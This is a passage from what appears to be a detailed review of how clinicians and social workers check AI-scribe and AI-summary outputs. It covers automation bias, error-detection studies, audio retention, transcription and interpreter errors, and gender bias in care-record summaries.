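The trial compared doctors who received wrong advice with doctors who received right advice, and had no group without advice. Part of the gap between the groups therefore comes from the right advice helping, rather than the wrong advice doing harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that there was no untrained group either. The trial shows that trained doctors are still susceptible to wrong advice, but not whether the training made them less so.

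Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but even very experienced reviewers can become much less accurate. Sánchez's review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

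In a smaller study from the same review, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the effect in ordinary screening may be smaller. But reviewers who use an omission detector to check summaries could react in the same way and treat the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is missing.

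Suppose that reviewers working alone find 50% of omissions. A service then adds a detector that flags 25% of them, and the reviewers act on every flag but find only 30% of the rest:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.30) ≈ 0.48

The service would have paid for a detector and caught slightly fewer omissions than before.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval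 1.4 to 13.9).

The true benefit could be quite small, and the researchers tested both parts of the nudge together, so it is unclear which part helped. The traffic light was an automatic check that flagged which recommendations doctors should doubt, so a service should not expect the same gain from a poster that reminds staff to be careful.

These experiments all tested diagnosis, and none asked doctors to check a summary. Checking a summary may be easier, because the reviewer can usually resolve doubts by consulting the recording or the record. It may also be harder, because the written cases gave the doctor all the facts, while someone reviewing a consultation note often has only their memory to check it against.

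### Reviewing with the source on the screen

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the real task. Three clinicians did 75 reviews of AI-written summaries of consultations and hospital stays, with the source beside each summary. They marked any important missing facts and edited the text. In the 38 reviews without software help, they found only 50.4% of the omissions, even though they had been told what to look for and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review, far longer than most clinics allow.

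Some of that half reflects disagreement about which omissions matter. A language model selected the omissions that counted, using one human-written summary per case as a guide. Two clinicians who labelled omissions for the same project did not fully agree with each other, so no reviewer could realistically have scored 100%.

In the other 37 reviews, software highlighted sentences in the summary that seemed unsupported and sentences in the source that seemed important and missing from the summary. Either the clinician or the software marked 79.0% of the omissions, and the reviews took no longer. But the share that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, and the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

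The 79.0% also includes omissions that the software displayed, whether or not the clinician acted on them. When the researchers used a model to check the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the highlighting. Clinicians also edited flagged and unflagged hallucinated sentences at about the same rate. So the highlighting showed reviewers more omissions, but there is little sign that it improved the summaries.

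The software also became less selective as the source got longer. To meet its safety target, it had to highlight 29% of the sentences in a consultation and 62% of those in the record of a hospital stay, which is so much that a reviewer may as well read the whole record.

### What doctors do with real notes

In the opinion piece *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026), an analyst at a medical billing company, cites two figures from the pilot at the University of California, Davis. 94.7% of the notes had no serious errors, and doctors signed nearly 15% of notes without edits. Bala interprets this to mean that a tool that is almost always right tempts doctors to stop checking.

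That may be true, but the original study by Taylor and colleagues can't show it, because the two figures come from different sets of notes. The 94.7% comes from 356 drafts that doctors rated for safety, and the 14.9% from 960 notes for which the supplier could provide editing data. Nobody recorded whether the doctors had read the unedited notes or whether those notes contained errors.

If the unedited notes were as likely as any others to contain a serious error, the share of all notes that were both unedited and seriously wrong would be:

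0.149 × 0.053 ≈ 0.8%

This would be about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes. The real number would be lower if doctors mostly left notes unedited because they had read them and found nothing wrong. But edited notes can keep their errors too, as the faulty replies to patients show, so there could be more than 60 serious errors on file in total.

The average share of words that doctors changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Specialty and writing style explain some of this variation, but a manager who wants to know whether any doctors have stopped reading the notes could start by comparing a few notes from the lightest editors with their recordings.

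When doctors do edit AI drafts, they often correct facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed drafts from 200 encounters and found that the most frequent edits concerned orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Changes to language style were much less common, at 7.2%.

Reviewers also seem to add much more than they remove. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. Some of the added text was probably information that nobody had said aloud, such as examination findings. Doctors may have deleted so little because the drafts contained few false statements, or because they seldom looked for them.

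Surveys can't show how many errors doctors miss, because doctors can report only the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 doctors, users of two scribes said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

The best result for human review comes from notes made with speech recognition. *For the record* cites a study in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were easier to catch because they were so common that nobody could assume a note was sound, and because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. Modern AI scribes make fewer errors, but the errors are harder to spot.

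### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

Suppose a GP signs 20 notes a day. At the rate doctors reported in the Davis pilot, about one draft a day would contain a serious error. If a better scribe reduced the rate to one in a thousand drafts, the GP would see a serious error about once every ten weeks. Between errors, careful reading would turn up nothing important, and skimming would seem to work just as well.

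The GP would also learn little from mistakes. Any harm from a missed error comes later, often in another service, so the reviewer usually gets no sign of it and the note still seems sound. Biro and colleagues suspect that something similar happened within their 18 messages, where the many sound drafts "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", a gradual loss of attention.

This means that a better tool can leave just as many errors on file as a worse one. Suppose that 5% of a scribe's notes contain a critical error and reviewers catch 70% of them. After an update, only 2% contain one, but the reviewers have come to trust the scribe and catch just 20%:

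- Before the update: 5% × 0.30 = 1.5% of notes still wrong
- After the update: 2% × 0.80 = 1.6% of notes still wrong

These figures are invented, and reviewers' attention may not drop this much. But if a service tests its reviewers once and assumes they will stay just as alert while the tool improves, it will probably underestimate how many errors remain after all checks.

### Reviewers who were present and reviewers who were not

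A GP who reviews the note of their own consultation remembers the patient. They know they never mentioned Prozac, and may notice that their advice about chest pain is missing. They also know things that no recording contains, such as what they saw when they examined the patient's skin.

A doctor's memory of a visit fades quickly. The doctors in the Davis pilot rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the ratings came more than 21 hours after it. The easiest improvement is for doctors to check each note before they call in the next patient. The recording should also stay available for a while, because a tired doctor who reads "no known allergies" may wrongly believe they asked about allergies.

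A doctor who signs a discharge summary for a patient whom colleagues treated can't check it from memory, and neither can a manager who approves another social worker's assessment. Without the source, they can judge only whether the summary is plausible. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated GP records, shows why that isn't enough. One AI summary stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the diabetes was getting worse. This is a common reason, so a reviewer would have little reason to question it. But the full record showed that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was worse.

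The doctors who replied to patients in Biro and colleagues' study had never met them, and the three clinicians who tested CARE worked from records and transcripts. Both sets of results are therefore a better guide to discharge and record summaries than to a GP's own notes. The Davis pilot gives no comparable detection rate because nobody compared its notes with the recordings. If some of a service's reviewers have met the patient and others have not, it needs to measure the two groups' detection rates separately.

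### Ways to arrange the review

People defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Explanations from the software do not reliably help, and they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A service will therefore probably gain more by making the evidence easy to see than by having the software explain its output. The arrangements below differ in how much evidence supports them.

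| Arrangement | Most useful for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source, or note the key facts, before opening the draft | Reviewers who were present | Plausible |
| Links from each claim to its source | Reviewers who were absent | One experiment with 20 lay readers |
| Separate confirmation of high-risk fields | Both | Plausible |
| A second reader | Summaries that could do the most harm | Plausible, if the readers work independently |
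| Protected time | Both | Plausible, but time alone is not enough |
| Flags from an automatic check | Both | Two small trials with mixed results |
| Planted errors | Measuring reviewers of either kind | Established in research as a measurement; only plausible as a way to keep reviewers alert |

**Reading the source first.** A reviewer who reads the draft first starts with its version of events. Sánchez describes a better pattern, in which the clinician forms a view before consulting the system. For a consultation note, the GP could jot down the diagnosis, any changed medicines, the allergies and the follow-up before opening the draft. The GP can then check the draft for each item instead of asking whether anything is missing. Checking for specific items made language models much better at finding omissions, but none of the trials above tested it on people.

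To check the summary fully, a doctor who was absent would have to read the whole record, which would use up the time the summary was meant to save. A realistic check is to read the medication chart, allergy list and list of outstanding tests first, and then the draft.

**Links to the source.** *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested links between summaries and their source notes with 20 people, mostly members of a patient and family advisory council. They answered questions about medical notes using GPT-4 summaries that contained real hallucinations. In one version, moving the cursor over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Readers gave 28 correct answers out of 40 (70%) with the links and 5 out of 40 (12.5%) without them. They took 1.8 minutes per question with the links and 2.9 without. Readers without links were about as confident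 as readers with them, although most of their answers were wrong.

The test's design partly explains the size of this effect. Each question pointed readers towards the part of the summary that contained the error, a hint that reviewers in a clinic don't get. Clinicians might also have done better without links than the lay readers did.

Links can also mislead. Experts checked 159 links and found that 12 were wrong and another 18 didn't quite match the meaning of the source. A reader who sees a link may assume that the source supports the claim and never check. If the speech recognition turned Cetraben into cetirizine, a reader who follows a link to the transcript will find the same mistake there, so important claims should link to the audio.

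To find omissions, reviewers need links from the source to the summary. In *Traceable Text*, a reader can hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covers. Any unhighlighted passage is a possible omission. This would suit a ten-minute consultation better than a hospital record, because most of a hospital record should be left out of the summary.

Machine-read ECGs, an older technology, offer some indirect support for keeping the evidence close to the claim. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. They evidently rejected it in the rest, perhaps because an ECG printout normally shows the tracing next to the machine's reading.

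**High-risk fields.** The reviewer could confirm drugs, doses, allergies and outstanding tests one at a time before the system accepts a signature. Errors in these fields cause many of the worst outcomes in a hazard log, and orders and prescriptions are among the items doctors correct most often. But reviewers soon start ticking boxes out of habit. A better design might leave the dose blank, have the reviewer enter it from the source, and have the software compare the entry with the draft. This takes longer, so it only makes sense for a short list of fields.

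**A second reader.** If one reader misses two-thirds of the errors and a second reader independently does the same, together they miss:

2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 ≈ 44%

Two readers will rarely be that independent, because both will find the same fluent sentences convincing. The second reader should at least not know that a colleague has already approved the summary. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

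**Protected time.** *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which is an hour and a half a day for 20 notes. At the CARE reviewers' pace, 20 notes would take nearly four hours. Two doctors who checked 150-word summaries and their links for Kambhamettu and colleagues usually needed 10 to 25 minutes per summary.

A scribe may not save enough time to cover this review. In the trial with 238 doctors, one product reduced their time on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no significant difference. Bala advises practices to protect the time a scribe saves. This is sensible, but a manager should measure the saving first, because a clinic that fills it with extra appointments will leave reviewers with less time than they had before.

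### Planting errors to measure reviewers

A service normally sees only the errors that its reviewers catch. Comparing signed notes with recordings will reveal some of those they miss, but finding enough rare errors this way would take thousands of notes. The team can estimate what share reviewers catch much sooner by planting errors, because it knows how many it planted.

The team could take copies of past drafts and put one error from the hazard log into each, such as a missing allergy or a daily dose that should be weekly. It should mix these with sound drafts to measure false alarms too. The reviewers then check the drafts with the sources and time limits they normally have. Reviewers who were not at the consultation can be tested on any suitable record. Reviewers who rely on memory are harder to test, because the draft must come from a consultation they have just held, perhaps with an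 actor.

Omissions planted to test reviewers need particular care because the missing fact may still appear elsewhere in the note, as Fox and colleagues found when they built their test pairs. For example, if an allergy is deleted from one paragraph but still appears in another, a reviewer who doesn't object may be right.

The test also needs enough planted errors. If reviewers catch 10 of 20, their true detection rate could be from about 30% to 70%. That is enough to show that a team misses many errors, but not to rank its members. Pooling results across a team gives a better estimate and makes the test feel less like an inspection of individuals.

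The measured rate will probably be too high, because people tend to try harder when they know they are being tested and the test contains far more errors than normal work does. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, which planted 127 errors in reports, warns that its results show how readers perform under a stress test rather than in routine practice. Planting occasional errors among live drafts would be more realistic and might keep reviewers alert. But a planted error that a reviewer misses could reach a patient, so the software would have to intercept every such draft at signing. Most services should plant errors only in copies on a separate system.

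### A fair comparison with human notes

Supporters of AI scribes can reasonably reply that people make mistakes in notes too. *MEDEC* (2024), a collection of clinical notes for testing error detection, cites an American survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported a mistake, and 40% of those patients thought it was serious. The radiology study found errors in 14.6% of 800 consecutive emergency reports, most often omissions.

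Clinicians also make some of the same kinds of error as scribes. Fox and colleagues examined two public collections, and their models found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in the first and 7.1 in the second. More than half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. Some notes turned a tentative remark into a firm diagnosis, as when a clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note recorded a definite one.

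None of these figures is comparable with the 31.3% of notes with errors in the three-scribe audit. Patients notice different things from a rater with a transcript, and the rate that Fox and colleagues reported depends heavily on the standard they chose. A fair comparison would require counting errors in both kinds of note in the same way.

The comparison should also use signed notes rather than raw drafts, and the scribe-drafted and clinician-written notes should come from equally busy clinics. A service could run a trial in its ordinary clinics for a few weeks, recording every consultation with the patient's agreement. Clinicians would use the scribe for a randomly chosen half of the consultations and write their own notes for the rest. Raters who don't know which notes the scribe drafted would then compare each signed note with its recording.

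The team should count critical errors separately by type, because the scribe could easily do better on omissions and worse on additions. It should also record how many minutes clinicians spent on each note. If the scribe does better overall, that would be partly due to the reviewers, so the service would have to repeat the comparison before reducing their review time.

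## What comparison with the source cannot show

Anyone who checks a summary against its source has to assume that the source is correct and contains everything that matters. If the source is wrong or incomplete, the summary can match it exactly and still mislead the next reader. Checking summaries one at a time also can't reveal a bias that shows only across many of them. Services therefore need controls outside the summary, such as keeping the recording longer or asking the patient.

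### When the transcript is wrong

A busy reviewer will usually check a note against the transcript, because reading is faster than listening. Automatic checks on consultation notes use the transcript too, so both can miss a wrongly transcribed word.

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage a few misheard words can do. They added background noise to recordings of 272 mock consultations and ran the clean and noisy versions through the same speech-recognition and language models. Mild, steady noise like that found in an office or near traffic raised the word error rate (roughly, the share of words the software gets wrong) from 16.54% to 17.25%, but doubled the share of unsafe outputs from 13.6% to 27.2%. In one transcript, "two hours" of intense pain became "two days". In another, a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless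 was recorded as managing only three or four steps.

The researchers also tried checking the outputs against the transcript. At the highest noise level, the software deleted safety-critical details that it could not support with an exact quotation. Unsafe outputs fell only from 40.4% to 33.5%, probably because many of the misheard words were in the transcript and could be quoted exactly. A language model graded the outputs. The speech model dates from 2023, so today's scribes may do better.

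The software can also attribute words to the wrong speaker. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) warns that this can turn a patient's complaint into a clinician's finding. If the patient says "my leg is swollen" and the transcript attributes the words to the doctor, a checker will find support in the transcript for an examination that never took place.

### How long to keep the audio

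Only the audio can settle these cases, and it may have been deleted. NHS England allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the summary, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. It also suggests that clinicians tell patients the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. A service that wants to keep recordings for longer must therefore change what its staff tell patients.

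A reviewer with only a transcript can't tell whether the patient actually said "two days", and how long the audio is kept varies widely. UCLA Health keeps it for 14 days and Microsoft's scribe for up to 90, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days. Commure's *Data retention policy* sets the period at six years, while Heidi states in *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* that it never keeps the audio.

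How long to keep audio should depend on how long errors take to surface. A patient may receive the letter after a week and notice a wrong drug only at the next prescription, so 14 days is probably too short. Keeping everything for years also has risks. Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* reports a lawyer's warning that keeping too much AI material creates legal exposure, and a large store of intimate conversations is a privacy risk. A reasonable compromise is to keep all audio for two or three months and a small random sample for longer, for audits.

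Deletion also has to stop when someone disputes a note. Under NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals* (information governance), a patient who challenges the accuracy of their data can ask the organisation to restrict its use. The organisation must then keep the recording until it has considered the request. If a retained recording contains a mistake, such as a diagnosis the doctor stated wrongly, the organisation must make sure its records identify the mistake so that later summaries don't repeat it.

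### When the record contains an old error

Audio cannot help a checker with a discharge summary that the software drafts from documents. Those documents can be unreliable, as Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) show in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*. A reviewer found 521 errors in the copied text of 173 notes that junior doctors wrote in an American intensive care unit in 2022, before such units commonly used AI to write notes. Of these notes, 149 (86%) had at least one error, and 79 (46%) included text from another author.

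According to one note, the patient had improved and the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. The patient had since got worse and was back on the drug. According to another note, there was no new imaging, but that line was copied from two days earlier, and the patient had had two scans or X-rays in the past 24 hours. If an AI summary repeated either error, comparing it with the note would not reveal the mistake.

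Most of the 521 errors were omissions, and some were probably minor. But the reviewer's method is worth copying. The reviewer checked the notes against the drug chart, test results, signed orders and specialists' recommendations, rather than against other notes. A service can check the drugs and results in a discharge summary the same way.

AI scribes could reduce this problem, because they write from a fresh conversation. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted emergency notes, though it did not assess their accuracy. But a scribe's errors become source material once a clinician signs the note. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, give the example of a wrong dose repeated in the next medication list. They want researchers to follow errors from the signed note into later referrals, orders and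 AI summaries.

### What the recording leaves out

A recording can be accurate and still lack the most important fact. A doctor may notice that a patient is grey and sweating, or that a husband answers every question, and not say so aloud. Some patients also hold back sensitive facts when they know a machine is recording.

NHS England suggests training staff in what to say during a recorded consultation. A doctor who says "your ankles are swollen" puts the finding on the recording. But a doctor who suspects that a patient's husband is violent can't say so in front of him, so the note needs a section that the clinician writes without the scribe. Automatic checks should skip this section, or they will flag true observations as unsupported. The clinician can also offer to turn the scribe off before asking about something sensitive.

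An interpreter can leave out part of what a patient says. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. One scribe repeated 11 of these errors in its notes and another repeated 12. Of the ten errors in interpreting what patients said, one scribe repeated eight and the other all ten. In one script, a patient said that they didn't hear well and sometimes had ringing in one ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and one scribe's note recorded "no other hearing problems".

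A reviewer who speaks only English could play back that recording and still approve the note. Someone who understands Spanish would catch the error, and NHS England suggests this kind of check when a scribe has translated a consultation. The software sometimes picked up details from the Spanish itself, as when one scribe recorded wheezing that the interpreter had left out. The test was small and used actors' scripts, so the exact rates mean little.

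The simplest check is to ask the patient. Before the consultation ends, the clinician can read back the main symptoms, allergies, medicines and plan, through the interpreter if there is one, and ask what is wrong or missing. The recording then includes any correction. Patients spot mistakes in their notes, but they can't confirm a blood result, and an interpreter who made a mistake earlier may repeat it.

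### When a model wrote the source

Summarising tools increasingly read notes that other models wrote. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (November 2026), Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested how this affects the next summary. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions from before clinicians used language models, added AI-written text, and had other models write the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

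The first experiment tested note bloat, the build-up of redundant text. The researchers told a model to summarise the earlier notes without adding anything, then inserted these summaries until they made up between 5% and 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted equal amounts of copied human text or standard template wording.

The AI summaries made later summaries slightly but consistently worse. When half of the record was inserted text, the main model's summaries scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, with AI summaries inserted than with snippets of human notes. The score of a single summary varies by about twice that much from run to run. When a quarter of the record was inserted text, all seven models' summaries were less similar to the doctors' own with AI summaries inserted than with copied human text.

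Human notes that a model had only reworded did no clear harm, so AI wording was not the cause. The later summaries were longer and contained more claims that were missing from the doctors' summaries, but hardly any more that contradicted them. Some of the apparent loss of quality may therefore be unnecessary detail rather than error.

The second experiment tested overcalls, which are diagnoses that a note presents as possible without good reason. For each patient, the researchers chose a condition that the record did not seem to mention. A model reworded one passage and then added the condition to it as an open possibility. The researchers compared summaries of the record with and without this addition.

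The main model repeated the planted condition in 24.6% of cases when that condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries' overall quality scores did not detectably change.

The models nearly always repeated the condition as a possibility, as the notes did. They had been told to preserve any uncertainty in the notes, so the summaries were faithful by the usual standard. A claim checker would find the planted sentence in the record and label the claim "supported". The two models with the highest accuracy ratings also repeated the most overcalls, which suggests that a more capable summariser may not solve the problem.

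An overcall stays on file, so each new summary is another chance to repeat it. If the chance is 24.6% each time and the summaries are independent, the chance that at least one of the next five repeats it is:

1 − (1 − 0.246)^5 ≈ 0.76

Liu and colleagues tested only one round. The true figure would be lower if models mostly repeat the same few overcalls, and higher if each repetition makes the next more likely.

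Not every planted condition was a real overcall. One author, a clinician, reviewed 24 cases and judged only 14 of the additions to be unsupported. The model had repeated seven of these, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Seven out of 14 does not estimate how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately chose half of the 24 cases from those where the condition had carried over. The experiment also can't show how often real scribes overcall.

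The obvious control is to mark machine-written text. NHS England suggests a line at the end of a letter saying that a scribe helped write it, or the code "Audio Dictation" if the scribe isn't connected to the record system. But the line is lost when someone copies a single paragraph, and the code could equally describe a letter that a doctor dictated word for word.

It would be more useful to label each passage and have the record system keep the label when someone copies the text. Summarising tools and claim checkers could then ignore earlier AI summaries and use the original notes and results. They can't ignore scribe notes, which may be the only record of a consultation. But if a diagnosis appears only in a scribe note, the reviewer should look for a test result or ask the clinician who signed the note. Liu and colleagues did not test labels, so the benefit of labelling is still a guess.

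### When the human note is a poor standard

Liu and colleagues used doctors' summaries as their standard, but these can be wrong too. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and compared the conversations with the notes. They counted 1,230 major points, which were likely to affect the patient's progress or delay discharge if nobody wrote them down. The notes left out 28.3% of these and got another 4.1% wrong. One patient said she still felt nauseous, but the note recorded that she denied nausea. If a hospital checked a scribe's summary against this note, it would count a correct report of her nausea as an error.

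Fox and colleagues found similar problems in the 98 clinician-written notes that they rejected as an answer key, every one of which differed materially from its transcript. The table breaks down these material discrepancies, meaning ones that could change the patient's understanding or care:

| Material discrepancy | 53 UK notes | 45 American notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing | 310 | 185 |
| Statement wrong | 139 | 57 |
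| Statement not supported by the transcript | 60 | 42 |
| Uncertain statement made definite | 57 | 36 |
| Average per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |

A clinician could fairly object that a good note leaves things out on purpose. The next doctor wants the diagnosis and the plan, not the whole conversation, and NHS England tells staff to remove details about other people that don't belong in the record. Fox and colleagues accept that a concise note can rightly omit facts, and that the UK notes were meant to be brief. Their standard was also very strict. Their software listed about 42 facts per consultation that a note must contain, while the people who wrote the consultations listed 24. Even after the software repaired the 98 notes, 17 still failed its strictest check.

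But deliberate omission can't explain the whole table. Suppose that every missing fact was a sensible choice, and that every unsupported statement was something the clinician saw but nobody said. The wrong and overconfident statements still remain:

- UK notes: (139 + 57) ÷ 53 ≈ 3.7 per note
- American notes: (57 + 36) ÷ 45 ≈ 2.1 per note

These figures depend on a single model's judgement, but they are high enough that nobody should use such notes as an answer key without first checking them against the recordings.

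To separate deliberate omissions from mistakes, a service needs to decide in advance what a note must contain. Fox and colleagues found that two models grading the importance of the same details agreed little more than they would by chance (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With written rules and worked examples, two graders reached 0.66, although that comparison used a different pair of models and a larger number of details. A ward could base its rules on its hazard log and require every letter to include allergies, changed medicines and pending tests. If something else is missing, the reviewer can ask the clinician whether they meant to leave it out.

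## Social-care records and people who cannot easily correct them

A hospital can check the dose in a discharge letter against the drug chart, but social workers have no equivalent chart to check whether a father is coping with two small children or whether a woman with dementia is safe alone at night. They have to rely on their own judgement and on what other people tell them, and those people may disagree. Councils use the resulting record to decide who gets support or protection, and a court may rely on it when deciding where a child will live.

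In social-care records, it matters who said what. Suppose a woman says her brother drinks every evening, and he denies it. If the summary states only that he drinks every evening, a claim checker may find those words in the transcript and label the claim "supported". The next social worker will read an accusation as a fact. Reviewers therefore need to check who made each important statement as well as its content.

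The record also lasts for years. In CELCIS's 2026 webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, pointed out that adults come back to read their childhood files. Until then they may not know what the files contain, and few people ask for corrections to records they have never read. In England, the Care Act 2014 entitles adults to a written record of their needs assessment, but they usually see the case notes behind it only if they ask for their file.

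### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute's study of AI scribes in social work, which Parker presented in February 2026, is based on 39 interviews. According to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on adult social-care law, the interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025 and covered 17 councils in England and Scotland. Most interviewees were social workers who used the tools, and the others included managers and technical experts.

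Most of them said that the tools saved time, from a few minutes here and there to half the time they spent on documents. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one worker could see four times as many people a month, and that another no longer turned on a laptop at weekends or late at night. Some said the scribe recorded things they might have forgotten. This benefits the record as well as the worker, because someone who writes up a visit from memory late at night will also leave things out.

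The same people had also seen serious errors. One scribe recorded suicidal thoughts for a client who had never mentioned any. The social worker noticed and removed the error before filing the note. Other mistakes reached the file, including wrong names in a child's record and a passage about somebody's cat. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, told the CELCIS webinar that irrelevant details can get in the way of what matters. He gave the example of a document that mentioned the weather or a pet when the social worker wanted it to cover the parents' fierce arguments, which were distressing the child. Another social worker called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

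Some interviewees checked each draft line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the council's system. No interviewees reported AI errors in their own filed records, but some thought they had seen them in colleagues' records. Those colleagues presumably trusted their own checking too, so a social worker's confidence is weak evidence that a record is right.

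Thirty-nine interviews can show that these errors happen but not how often. Most of the councils couldn't say either, because their evaluations tended to measure time saved. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute called the councils' approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". A few councils with more resources ran thorough evaluations that involved people who had been in care. But one manager wanted to find out whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one, which would double the number of drafts to check and use up the time for checking them.

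The government's own example has the same weakness. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that a tool in Swindon cut the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation itself from 90 minutes to 30. Some of the time saved in the conversation must come from no longer stopping to take notes. Morgan's staff estimated that note-taking used up 30% to 40% of some complex meetings. At 40% of a 90-minute conversation, note-taking would explain 36 of the 60 minutes saved. Better preparation may explain the other 24, or the person may no longer have had time to say some things. The announcement gives no figures on how complete or accurate the shorter assessments were.

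Councils also differ in how they use the time AI tools save. Morgan's council decided at the start not to use the tool to save money or to give social workers more cases. Worcestershire is cutting 22 social-care jobs, and an AI tool could help replace them, according to *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026). A council that has already budgeted for the savings will find it hard to set aside any of the saved hours for checking.

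### Who answers for an error

Parker's study found that social workers accept full responsibility for what the tools write, although they disagree about how reliable the tools are and what a proper check involves. The institute thinks it is unclear whether the social worker, the council or the company that built the model should answer for a wrong decision that starts with an AI error. A social worker given two minutes per draft has little control over the outcome. Some councils avoid the problem by banning AI scribes from statutory work, which the law requires them to do. Some police forces don't allow scribes in joint meetings about a child.

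Morgan describes the tool as a Dictaphone with a typist built in. Unlike a typist, the tool also decides what to leave out of a conversation, so the social worker's responsibility for its notes is less straightforward than the comparison with signing typed work suggests. Morgan's council requires staff to edit every note, and line managers also check that records are personal to the family and don't look machine-written. The managers' check should catch stock phrases, but it would miss a false statement written in a natural style.

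### The same needs, described for a man and for a woman

A social worker who remembers the visit may notice a wrong name or an invented risk, but will find it much harder to notice a slight difference in emphasis between groups of people. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a study from the London School of Economics, tested whether language models summarise the same needs differently for men and women.

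The test used social workers' written descriptions of older people's needs, from a London council's records for 2010 to 2020. Llama 3, a model from Meta, tidied the spelling of each text and then made a copy that changed only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Rickman left out texts that would not describe a comparable situation after the change, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. He then used a program to compare the two versions sentence by sentence and dropped any pair whose word counts didn't match, which left 617 pairs.

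Four models summarised both versions of each text at six length settings, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and the other two, BART and T5, were 2019 models included for comparison. Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most:

| Term in Gemma's summaries | Women's versions | Men's versions |
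|---|---|---|
| Physical-health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental-health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "health complications". In another, the man's summary described an 84-year-old living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. The woman's summary, based on the same history, described her as "independent" despite her limitations. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms to see whether the models had invented diagnoses for the men, and found only 18 invented terms across all four models and both genders. Gemma had mostly left out the women's conditions.

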